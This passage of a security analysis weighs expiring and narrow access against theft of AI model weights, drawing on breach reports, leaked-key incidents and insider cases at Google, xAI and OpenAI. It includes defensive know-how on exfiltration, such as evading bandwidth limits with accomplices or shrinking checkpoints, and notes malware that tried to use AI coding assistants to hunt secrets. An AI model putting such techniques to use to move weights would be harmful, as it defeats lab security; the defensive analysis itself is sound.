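Local approval seems to have been quicker, but the people making the decisions sometimes lacked the training or authority for them. One employee complained of waiting months under local approval for a reply about a SharePoint site, whereas the central process at least gave each request a number to use when following up. These are counts of what volunteers chose to mention, not measured waiting times, and the two systems may have had different numbers of users. They still support local approval for ordinary datasets, with a request number, a deadline for replying and some training for the owners. Bartsch's comparison gives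 no reason to relax the rules for weights, where a bad decision does much more harm than a slow one.

The figures for bundles and rotas, by contrast, are only calculations for an invented laboratory. A real laboratory could test them by giving bundles to a random half of its projects and to the rest three months later. It should compare how long people wait, how many jobs fail for lack of access and how many accelerator-hours those failures waste. It should also search for copies of checkpoints outside their approved folders, since requests might fall only because people are bypassing the system. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that complaints are a poor guide because employees stop complaining once they find a workaround.

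## Evidence on stolen credentials

Slowing research is only justified if the limits prevent thefts. The best test would be to randomly assign half of a set of similar companies to introduce expiring access, then count the thefts in each half for several years. Counting thefts at the same companies before and after they introduced expiring access would be weaker but still useful. None of the company accounts or breach reports discussed here makes either comparison.

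Companies have instead measured how much access a thief might find in a stolen account. This is good evidence about exposure, but a large fall in exposure may prevent few thefts if thieves can wait for the next grant. Breach statistics from thousands of real attacks show how intruders get in and how long they stay, but they don't compare victims whose access expired with those whose access didn't. A single well-documented incident can show whether an expiry date would have mattered in that case. Expert judgement, on which RAND based its security levels, is weaker evidence still, because the experts are predicting effects that nobody has measured.

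### How breaches begin

The largest of these counts is the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) by Verizon, the American telecoms company. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries over about a year ending in autumn 2025. Almost a hundred organisations contributed data, including law enforcement agencies, insurance brokers and firms that investigate breaches.

Excluding accidents and misuse by insiders, 13% of the breaches began with credential abuse (logging in with stolen or weak credentials) and 31% began with exploited software flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), this was the first time in the Verizon report's 19-year history that stolen credentials were not the most common starting point.

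Orlando (2026) points out in *What the Verizon DBIR tells us about how breaches happen in 2026* that part of that decline comes from a change in categories. Verizon moved some cases into a new category called pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to trick someone into giving access. Without the change, credential abuse would have started 16% of breaches, down from 22% a year earlier. Orlando works for Push Security, which sells protection against attacks on logins, so he has an interest in keeping attention on them, but he attributes the adjusted figure to Verizon's report.

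How a breach begins is also a poor guide to how often access limits would matter, because an intruder who gets in through an unpatched server may still need someone's permissions to reach anything valuable. According to Orlando, Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39% of breaches. Expiring access might have helped in some of these, but we can't tell from this figure how many of the credentials would have expired before the attackers used them.

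Some evidence also supports narrow permissions. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 83% of the incidents in which attackers gained higher privileges didn't involve exploiting a software flaw. CIS, which publishes guides to configuring computers securely, says attackers often rely on excessive permissions, configuration mistakes and credential abuse, but it gives no separate figure for excessive permissions.

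Companies that investigate breaches publish very different figures. Stolen credentials were the starting point for 9% of the attacks that Google's Mandiant investigated in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) states that identity weaknesses played a material role in nearly 90% of its investigations. Most of the gap probably exists because the companies counted different things. An identity weakness can play a material role at any stage of an attack and need not involve a stolen password. Both companies sell security services, and their cases come from clients whose problems were serious enough to need outside help.

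Verizon's figures on ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay) are easy to misread. Attackers often buy logins collected by infostealers, programs that copy saved passwords and session cookies from a computer. SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* reports that 73% of ransomware victims had an infostealer infection or credential leak in the year before the attack. For half of those victims, an infection or leak occurred within 95 days of the attack. That is about 37% of all victims, but Orlando gives the figure as half of all victims and claims that it draws "a causal line" from credential theft to ransomware.

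Verizon's data don't show that leaks lead to ransomware, because leaks are so common. SpyCloud, which sells data on stolen credentials, gives a median of seven leaks a year for small organisations in the dataset and 20 for larger ones. An organisation with seven leaks a year at random times has an 84% chance of at least one in any 95-day period, whether or not an attack follows. Verizon would need to compare the victims with similar organisations that were not attacked.

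### How long leaked keys keep working

A developer who pastes a key into public code can withdraw it as soon as someone notices. Many don't. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) retested secrets, such as passwords and keys, that had leaked in 2022 and worked at the time. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% in January 2026. GitGuardian also gives figures for later leaks:

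| Year of the leak | Still working when retested |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

Owners who withdraw a leaked secret seem to do so early. About 23% of the secrets from 2025 had stopped working, but only 36% of those from 2022 had, even though their owners had three more years to act. According to GitGuardian, teams leave leaked keys active because they fear that replacing one a program still uses would cause an outage. Other teams may never have learned of the leak.

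GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked secrets, so it benefits from alarming figures. Its sample consists of secrets that someone had already handled carelessly, so their owners are probably worse than average at revoking them. The company also acknowledges that many working secrets give access to little of value.

Verizon's 2025 report gave a median of 94 days to fix secrets leaked in GitHub repositories, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). This can't describe the same set of leaks as GitGuardian's result, because 64% of GitGuardian's secrets couldn't still have worked years later if owners had fixed half of them within 94 days. Verizon's median may cover only leaks that someone eventually fixed.

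People are also slow to correct permissions. Verizon found that it took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak passwords and misconfigured permissions in the cloud accounts of companies' suppliers.

These figures are probably the best statistical argument for automatic expiry. A token that lasts an hour stops working within the hour, even if its owner never learns of the leak or is too worried about an outage to revoke it. A leaked refresh token would still be a problem.

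### How long intruders stay

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a median of 14 days between an intruder's arrival and discovery, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities.

With 20 eight-hour grants a year, as in the earlier example, a thief would have a 54% chance of finding one open within 14 days and a 99.9% chance within 122 days. A laboratory should rely more on the 122-day figure when it considers spies, who have good reason to want model weights. The 14-day general median includes criminals who want money, such as ransomware gangs, which reveal themselves when they demand payment.

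According to SecurityWeek, victims discovered the breach themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases and learned of it from someone outside the organization in 34%. These figures exclude undetected breaches.

In the fastest cases that Palo Alto Networks investigated, attackers went from first access to stealing data in 72 minutes, four times faster than in the previous year's report. Expiring grants should work well against attackers this fast. With the same 20 grants a year, a researcher would have a grant open during only about 2% of 72-minute intrusions into their account. A typical attacker probably takes longer, however.

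### What changed when companies removed standing access

Segment, a company that manages customer data for other businesses, has published one of the more detailed accounts of removing standing access, Li's *Access Service*. One engineering manager used to review every request by hand, and access he approved lasted until the employee left. When Segment compared the privileged roles people held with those they had used in the previous 30 days, it found that 60% of the access had gone unused.

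Segment then built a tool that let engineers request one role for a fixed period, such as a day or four weeks, and sent the request to colleagues who knew the system. Afterwards, nobody had permanent access to privileged roles in Amazon's or Google's cloud. The number of people with privileged access at a given moment fell by 90%. If that moment was typical, exposure in person-hours fell by about 90% too.

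A thief who could wait would have found more access than that snapshot suggests, because more people used the privileged roles during the month than held them at the end of it. Thieves also had some extra time because the tool checked for expired grants only once a day, and a one-day grant could last nearly two days. For less sensitive roles only, Segment let engineers choose access that renewed itself whenever they used it, and a thief using an engineer's account would have renewed it too.

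Li doesn't report how many accounts attackers took over before or after the change, or whether any attacker reached customer data. The 90% figure therefore measures only a fall in exposure at one company, as reported by the people who built the tool.

ramimac.me's *Just-in-Time Cloud Access* (2023), which dates Li's account to 2021, lists accounts of temporary access from 22 companies, including OpenAI's description of AccessManager. The length of the list shows that many companies find such systems workable. It doesn't show that they suffer fewer thefts.

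*Interview with Travis McPeak* (Farrow, 2018) describes how Netflix trims its applications' permissions with a tool called Repokid. A new application gets a standard set of mostly harmless permissions and later loses those it hasn't used. If this breaks the application, engineers can restore the earlier permissions by pressing a button. An unused application eventually loses all its permissions, which is valuable because old applications often go without security updates.

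McPeak, then a Netflix security engineer, said the company doesn't use Repokid on applications that need a permission only rarely, because the tool would wrongly remove that permission. The interview doesn't give the number of permissions Netflix's applications had before and after the change.

In a later talk, McPeak and a colleague said Netflix had moved developers from cloud credentials that lasted six hours to a tool that issued one-hour ones, according to tl;dr sec's *Netflix's Layered Approach to Reducing Risk of Credential Compromise*. But the speakers considered their biggest success to be a rule that the credentials work only from Netflix's own network. That makes sense, because without the rule a thief elsewhere could use a stolen one-hour credential until it expired. The rule wouldn't stop a thief who had already broken into a computer on the network.

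Netflix also raised an alarm whenever someone called a cloud service the company never used, because intruders often try many services to find out what a stolen credential can do. The speakers said the alarm had quickly caught outside bug bounty researchers. These researchers were trying to get in, but the result tested the alarm rather than the shorter-lived credentials.

### Google's figure is about outages

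Google estimates that a related system, Zero Touch Prod, could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages the company evaluated. Under this system, engineers don't change live services by hand. Automation must make each change, software must check it first, or an engineer must use an emergency path that records what they do.

Google's engineers estimated the number by deciding which kinds of outage the system might affect, reading a sample of the reports on past outages, and extrapolating to the rest (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019, *Zero Touch Prod*). They concluded that the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the system.

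The 13% is a judgement about what would have happened, not a measured fall in outages. It also isn't an estimate of how many thefts the system would prevent. Most of Czapiński and Wolafka's examples are mistakes, such as an engineer typing the wrong cluster's name or running a script that deletes too much. A control that catches such mistakes might do very little against a thief who knows exactly which file to copy.

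They do expect Zero Touch Prod to reduce unauthorised access to users' data, because engineers can reach that data only through a gateway that limits their queries and can require a colleague's approval. They give no figure for the reduction. An AI laboratory could reasonably cite Google's estimate as a reason to restrict who can delete checkpoints or stop training jobs, but not as evidence about stolen weights.

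### Microsoft's 38-terabyte link

In June 2023, the cloud security company Wiz found a link in a public code repository belonging to Microsoft's AI research division. The researchers had posted it so that outsiders could download image-recognition models, but it gave access to their entire storage account. Wiz reported that this exposed 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers that contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

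The link included a shared access signature, a token that lets anyone who has the link use the storage. Its history, as Wiz set it out in September 2023, was:

```
20 July 2020:      researchers publish the link, expiring 5 October 2021
6 October 2021:    they extend it to 6 October 2051
22 June 2023:      Wiz reports the problem to Microsoft
24 June 2023:      Microsoft cancels the token
```

A narrower scope would have prevented nearly all the harm. If the token had allowed people to read only the folder of public models, they could have downloaded only the files that Microsoft wanted to share, and it wouldn't have mattered much that the token lasted until 2051. The actual token also gave full control over the files. Wiz warned that an attacker could have added malicious code to the models, which would then have run on the computers of people who opened them. Read-only access would have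 prevented this.

A shorter token lifetime would have helped less. The token worked for about 1,070 days. If the researchers had let it expire on the original date, it would have worked for 442 days, or 59% fewer. That would still have been plenty of time to copy the backups. An eight-hour limit would have made a public download link useless, so the researchers would have needed another way to share the models. The first expiry date prompted someone to look at the token again, and that person extended it by 30 years.

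Central issuance, where one service creates every token, could have stopped that extension. Anyone with the storage account's key can create this kind of token on their own computer without leaving a record in Microsoft's cloud service, so a security team can't list these tokens or their expiry dates. To cancel one, the team has to replace the key, which also cancels every other token signed with it. A central service could have kept a list of tokens, rejected a 30-year expiry, and prompted the requester to explain why a public link needed permission to delete files.

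Central checks can also fail. Microsoft said its own scanner for public code had found the link but wrongly marked it as a false alarm. The company also said the incident had exposed no customer data. Wiz documented an exposure, so its findings don't show how often thieves find and use such links.

### A leaked xAI key and a malicious package

An employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published one of its keys in a GitHub repository in 2025. The news site KrebsOnSecurity reported that anyone with the key could send questions to at least 60 private models, including unreleased versions of Grok and models that appeared to have been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, which had found the key, said it warned the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, so GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team.

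An eight-hour key would have expired on its own about 59 days earlier, even though the employee apparently didn't act on the warning. A key restricted to the one model the employee was working on would have protected the others from the start. The actual key let people query the models, but there was no report that it let them download the weights. Someone could still have used the answers to learn about unreleased models or train an imitation.

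Thieves can also collect developers' tokens by hiding malicious code in packages, the ready-made software that programmers download and build on. In August 2025, attackers stole a publishing token from the developers of Nx, a popular set of programming tools, and used it to release malicious versions, which were available for several hours. The code searched each computer that installed one for GitHub tokens, cloud credentials and other keys, then posted what it found in a public repository under the victim's account. It also tried to use AI coding assistants on the victim's computer in the search.

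Over the following days, attackers used some of the stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. Tokens that expired after an hour would no longer have worked by then, but the malicious code could still have used any token that was valid while it ran. A laboratory can reduce that risk by installing new packages in an isolated environment with no access to weights or to a researcher's login.

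Nx's developers later replaced their permanent publishing token with short-lived credentials that their build system receives for each release, which makes a copied credential almost useless. But the attackers stole the original token by getting the build system to run their commands. Someone who can do that may be able to publish a package from inside the system, much as the thief ran a job as math-trainer.

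### When expiry comes too late

In autumn 2023, an intruder broke into the customer support system of Okta, which runs login services for other companies. Customers had uploaded recordings of their browser activity so Okta's staff could diagnose faults. Some recordings contained session tokens, which prove that a person has already signed in. Okta later said the intruder had obtained files from 134 customers and used stolen tokens to take over the sessions of five of them.

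One of the five was BeyondTrust, which sells access-control software. It reported that the intruder tried to use an administrator's session within 30 minutes of the upload. An eight-hour session wouldn't have expired by then, and a one-hour session might not have either. The administrator had signed in properly, so requiring a hardware key at sign-in would have made no difference. BeyondTrust blocked the attack because its rules restricted what the session could do from an unfamiliar device, and because its staff noticed an administrator account that the intruder had created.

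Another Okta customer, the internet company Cloudflare, replaced thousands of credentials after the breach but missed one access token and three service accounts, which it wrongly believed nobody used. In November 2023, weeks after the theft, an intruder used them to enter some of Cloudflare's internal systems. Credentials that expired after a day would have been useless by then. Expiry could therefore have prevented this attack, although the other attack that followed the Okta breach happened too quickly for most expiry dates to stop it.

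An attacker who controls the access system does not need to steal tokens. In 2023, a hacking group linked to China obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens for its consumer services. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, tokens signed with this key also opened the email accounts of organisations, including the US State Department. The group could create new tokens whenever it needed them and set any expiry time, so a one-hour limit on tokens would not have stopped it.

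A time limit on Microsoft's signing key might have helped prevent the breach. Microsoft created the key in 2016, and the US Cyber Safety Review Board found that it stopped replacing such keys in 2021, after the manual process caused an outage. A laboratory that gives its researchers eight-hour grants could make the same mistake if it keeps using the same key to sign those grants for years because staff fear that changing it will cause an outage.

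## Evidence on insiders

An employee who wants to steal has an easier job than an intruder with a stolen login, because the intruder has to find a credential that still works, while the laboratory will issue one to the employee. If the mathematics researcher had planned to sell the two older checkpoints, she could have given her approver the same reason and received the same eight hours of access. She could still have copied the files before the access expired.

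Expiring access helps more when the motive to steal arises after the access has ended. Suppose a researcher works with the weights in March, and a competitor offers her a job in September. With standing access, she could copy the weights on the day of the offer. If her last grant ended in March, she would have to invent a reason for new access and put it to a colleague, and investigators could later find the request. Someone who joined the laboratory to steal would copy the weights in March, while the grant was still active.

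### How much an insider can copy in eight hours

The amount an insider can take during a grant depends on how fast data can leave the laboratory. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, so:

```
100 MB per second × 28,800 seconds = 2.88 TB
  1 MB per second × 28,800 seconds = 28.8 GB
```

At the higher speed, one grant is enough to copy a whole two-terabyte checkpoint. At the lower speed, the insider gets 1.4% of it, which is probably useless without the rest. The table assumes that the researcher gets 20 eight-hour grants a year, as before, and can send data out only while a grant is open.

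| Limit on outgoing data | Copied in one grant | Grants needed for two terabytes | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MB per second | 2.88 TB | 1 | Less than a day |
| 10 MB per second | 288 GB | 7 | About 4 months |
| 1 MB per second | 28.8 GB | 70 | 3.5 years |

After 3.5 years, the model would be badly out of date. The insider would also have sent data at the maximum speed on 70 separate days, and the security team could have noticed on any of them.

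Anthropic limits egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave a system, for the secure environments that hold its model weights. Security software can block traffic when the volume looks unusual. Anthropic considered these controls more experimental than its other new measures, many of which followed established practice elsewhere. To introduce them, the company had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which it says also improved its ability to detect attacks. It sees the limits as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, which it may eventually have to do.

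A bandwidth limit is especially useful against insiders because it doesn't depend on anyone judging their motives. The checkpoint will still take years to copy even if the approver trusts the researcher completely.

However, if the limit of 1 MB per second applies to each account separately, ten accomplices could copy the checkpoint in seven grants each. A single limit for the whole environment prevents this, but the laboratory then needs a separate, closely guarded route for legitimate transfers, such as sending a finished model to the servers that customers use. An insider could also shrink the checkpoint before sending it by rounding the model's numbers. This usually makes the model slightly worse but can cut the file to a quarter of its size, which would reduce the 70 grants to 18.

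None of this does much to protect a short secret. To prevent someone from sending out a two-kilobyte training recipe during an eight-hour grant, the laboratory would have to limit outgoing data to about one character every 14 seconds, which would make work impossible.

### Basic and sophisticated insiders

Anthropic's 2025 policy distinguished basic insiders, who have neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights, from sophisticated insiders, who have persistent access or can request time-limited access. The ASL-3 security standard committed Anthropic to robust controls against basic insiders, but not against sophisticated insiders or any insider compromised by a state.

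The names are misleading because "sophisticated" describes which systems people can get access to, not how skilled they are. The mathematics researcher counts as sophisticated even if she knows nothing about hacking, while a talented hacker in the finance department counts as basic as long as he can't request access to the systems that process weights.

The definition also treats standing access and just-in-time access alike. In the earlier example, moving 200 researchers from standing access to eight-hour grants cut exposure by about 98%. All 200 would still be sophisticated insiders, because each can request access. The number falls only if the laboratory shortens the list of people allowed to make requests. If only 30 of the 200 ever need the weights, the laboratory could remove the other 170 from the list, which would make them basic insiders, whom the standard covers.

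Anthropic excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, including those that compromise insiders, because it expected further testing to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This reasoning applies better to a government than to a disgruntled researcher, who could sell the weights to one of the criminal groups the standard was meant to stop.

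Sophisticated insiders were outside the standard, but some controls still applied to them. They needed a second person's authorisation to reach the weights, for example, and were subject to the bandwidth limits. Anthropic didn't claim that these controls would be enough, and it committed to strengthening them as it prepared for higher security levels.

### Whether the standard covered partners' staff

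Anthropic runs its models partly on other companies' machines, and people argued publicly about whether the standard covered those companies' employees. A critic pointed out that data-centre executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft have access to "systems that process model weights". Read literally, the definition of a sophisticated insider included these executives, so Anthropic would have excluded many people outside the company from a standard that readers would expect to cover them.

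An Anthropic employee replied that they had understood "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorised access to the weights. They had asked around and still weren't sure why the policy used different words. On this reading, the standard did cover a partner's employee who could touch the machines but wasn't authorised to access the weights. The Anthropic employee had the impression that the company was highly protected against such people, but added that this wasn't their decision and that they didn't know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners' security.

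The critic thought this answer left Anthropic in breach of its own policy. If the standard covered those people, Anthropic had to be highly protected against them, but the critic believed a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could extract the weights. Another participant disagreed, citing Amazon's Nitro servers, which Amazon designed so that its staff cannot read customers' data. NCC Group, a security company, had reviewed that design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. The critic answered that attackers with physical access to hardware have often defeated such protections.

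The critic was right about the wording. Anthropic could have avoided the confusion with a one-sentence definition based on authorised access to weights. It is much harder to judge from outside whether partners' staff could steal the weights. Anthropic required partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, which suggests that it meant to cover their employees. But the requirement isn't evidence that partners meet it, and a review of one provider's design is weak evidence about another provider's data centre.

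These definitions come from version 2.2 of the policy, which Anthropic replaced with version 3.0 in February 2026, so the same line between basic and sophisticated insiders may no longer apply. An outside reviewer of the company's current protections should ask specifically about researchers who can request access to the weights and partners' employees who can reach the machines.

### Linwei Ding at Google

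Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and developed software for the supercomputing data centres where the company trains AI models. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential information about those data centres. Prosecutors alleged that he began copying this information three years later, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Over about a year, he allegedly uploaded more than 500 confidential files while secretly starting work at two AI start-ups in China, one of which he had founded.

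Prosecutors alleged that Ding copied the contents of files into Apple's Notes application, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded those to his own Google Cloud account.

Google learned of some uploads in December 2023, and an internal investigator confronted Ding. He allegedly replied that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. Prosecutors also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge three times that week to make him appear to be in the building. Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned by email. Soon afterwards, Google found out that he had pitched his company to investors in China.

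Ding was originally indicted on four counts of trade-secret theft. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The verdict doesn't confirm every detail in the early accounts, such as the story about the badge.

Expiring access would probably have made little difference. Ding worked on this software for years, so a manager and a second approver would both have had good reason to renew his access. Narrower permissions would have protected only the files he didn't need for his work. A bandwidth limit would have been useless, since 500 files in a year is about two per working day.

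Controls on copying would have come closer to stopping him. A company laptop could block uploads to personal cloud accounts. It could also track sensitive text after someone pastes it into another application, since a monitoring system that looks only for the original files could miss a PDF made from a note.

Monitoring caught Ding, but only after most of the alleged copying. Two uploads in one day look harmless, so to catch him sooner the security team would have needed to add up what each person sent to personal accounts over several months. It could also have compared badge records with the location of each person's laptop. Cutting off his access when he resigned would not have protected anything he had already uploaded.

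### Xuechen Li at xAI

xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, in August 2025. He had helped to develop Grok and so had access to confidential work on it. xAI alleged that in July he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage, shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI stock. He resigned within days.

xAI alleges in a civil lawsuit that it discovered the copying in August by reviewing its security logs, and that Li admitted at a meeting that month to taking files and concealing what he had done. In September 2025 a judge temporarily restricted the work Li could do at OpenAI. Courts use such orders to prevent possible harm while a case continues, so the order didn't establish that the allegations were true.

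If xAI's account is right, the theft happened in a short burst just before he left, whereas Ding's took about a year. Closing his account on his last day would have been too late. Revoking access would have stopped the copying only if xAI had done it before he resigned, when it may not have known he was leaving.

Expiring access might have helped more here than in Ding's case. An engineer about to leave has less need for files from old projects, and if his access to them had already lapsed, he would have had to request it again. A second approver might have questioned a broad request in his final week, but wouldn't necessarily have known about the job offer. Neither control would have affected files already saved on his laptop, unless those copies expired too.

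xAI reviewed its logs two weeks after the transfer, when it could only identify what it had lost. The most useful change would probably have been software that blocks uploads to personal storage or alerts someone within minutes, which could have kept the files inside the company.

Selling stock is a poor warning sign of theft, though this sale looks suspicious in hindsight. If 300 employees sell shares in a year and one of them steals something, investigating every seller would mean investigating 299 innocent people.

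### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. On 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there since about 28 September. People in that room often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, and Alfozan was not authorized to enter it or join those meetings.

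The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reported that the recorder was a small circuit board that anyone could buy for $24. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan had asked an internal productivity tool where the company's leaders and outside partners met. They also allege that someone used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask how to record audio and encrypt a memory card.

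OpenAI says it used AI to identify Alfozan. Footage showed him near the room, but the room had no camera in late September, so no footage shows the installation. OpenAI then installed one, which allegedly recorded him checking behind the television on 5 October, and security staff found a second, similar device in a bag he had left unattended, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) describes the 5 October footage as showing him planting the device, but OpenAI had already removed it from the television.

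OpenAI recovered no files from the recorder's memory card. Prosecutors later claimed to have found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that some had AI-generated transcripts, and that he appeared to have uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox. His phone allegedly contained a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership. If the recordings do date from throughout September, a device installed around the 28th can't have made all of them, so there must have been an earlier installation or another device.

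The indictment of 27 October accuses Alfozan of intercepting oral communications, a narrower charge than some of the publicity suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) points out that the indictment does not accuse him of stealing trade secrets or economic espionage. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have stressed his frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government, while his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to it.

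In November, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. About a week later, one of them told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Having such material doesn't prove theft. The judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond. Prosecutors asked the court on 25 November to revoke it, and Focal News reported that the hearing would be on 3 December. The court had set his trial for 20 January, though the defence planned to ask for a delay.

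Limits on access to files would have done almost nothing to stop what prosecutors describe, because nobody needs an access grant or a second person's approval to record a conversation. An hour of speech, compressed to 16 kilobits per second, is about 7 megabytes. It could be sent out in about seven seconds under a limit of 1 MB per second, and a recorder with its own memory card doesn't need the laboratory's network.

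A lock that opened the meeting room only for people invited to a meeting would have made the recorder harder to plant, though the laboratory would still have had to check for anyone who slipped in with a colleague. The productivity tool could have hidden executives' whereabouts from people with no reason to know them. Anthropic's 2025 list of ways to attack its model weights includes breaking into offices to place surveillance implants, so laboratories already had reason to search their meeting rooms.

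OpenAI said in October that it had no sign that Alfozan had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Good controls on those files could explain this, but Alfozan may also never have tried to take them.

He remained an employee until his arrest on 9 October, four days after security staff allegedly found the device in his bag. A company may have good reasons to keep a suspect employed for a few days, since dismissal would warn him. Expiring access could be useful during that time because suddenly removing standing access may also alert him. With short grants, the laboratory can let them lapse and hold up the next approval, which looks like an ordinary administrative delay.

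### Thefts that never reach court

These cases can't show how common insider theft is, because a case reaches court only if the company notices the theft, identifies a suspect, and decides that suing is worth the publicity. Suppose 20 insiders copy files and another 20 take ideas they remember. If companies detect half of the copying but only one in 20 of the thefts from memory, they will find ten cases of copying and one theft from memory. A reader of the resulting lawsuits would conclude that copying was ten times as common, although the two were equally common.

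A company with better monitoring will also tend to find more cases, so a laboratory with no known thefts may not be looking for them. The public record therefore misses undetected thefts. It also contains little about insiders whom the access limits stopped or deterred, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

Figures from companies that investigate breaches cover more incidents but have a similar bias. Mandiant found that North Korean IT workers were employed for a median of 122 days before discovery, but this figure leaves out any who are still employed. An infiltrator with 20 eight-hour grants a year would receive about seven in 122 days, enough time to copy a two-terabyte checkpoint at 10 MB per second, but only a tenth of it at 1 MB per second.

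A laboratory could get better evidence by staging thefts. It could ask a few trusted researchers to try to remove a decoy checkpoint and training recipe, using only their normal access, without warning their approvers or the security analysts. If half of them worked under standing access and half under expiring grants, the laboratory could compare how much each group got out and how long it took anyone to notice. The test could show whether a determined employee with a plausible reason would succeed, but it couldn't measure deterrence, because the volunteers would know they wouldn't lose their jobs.
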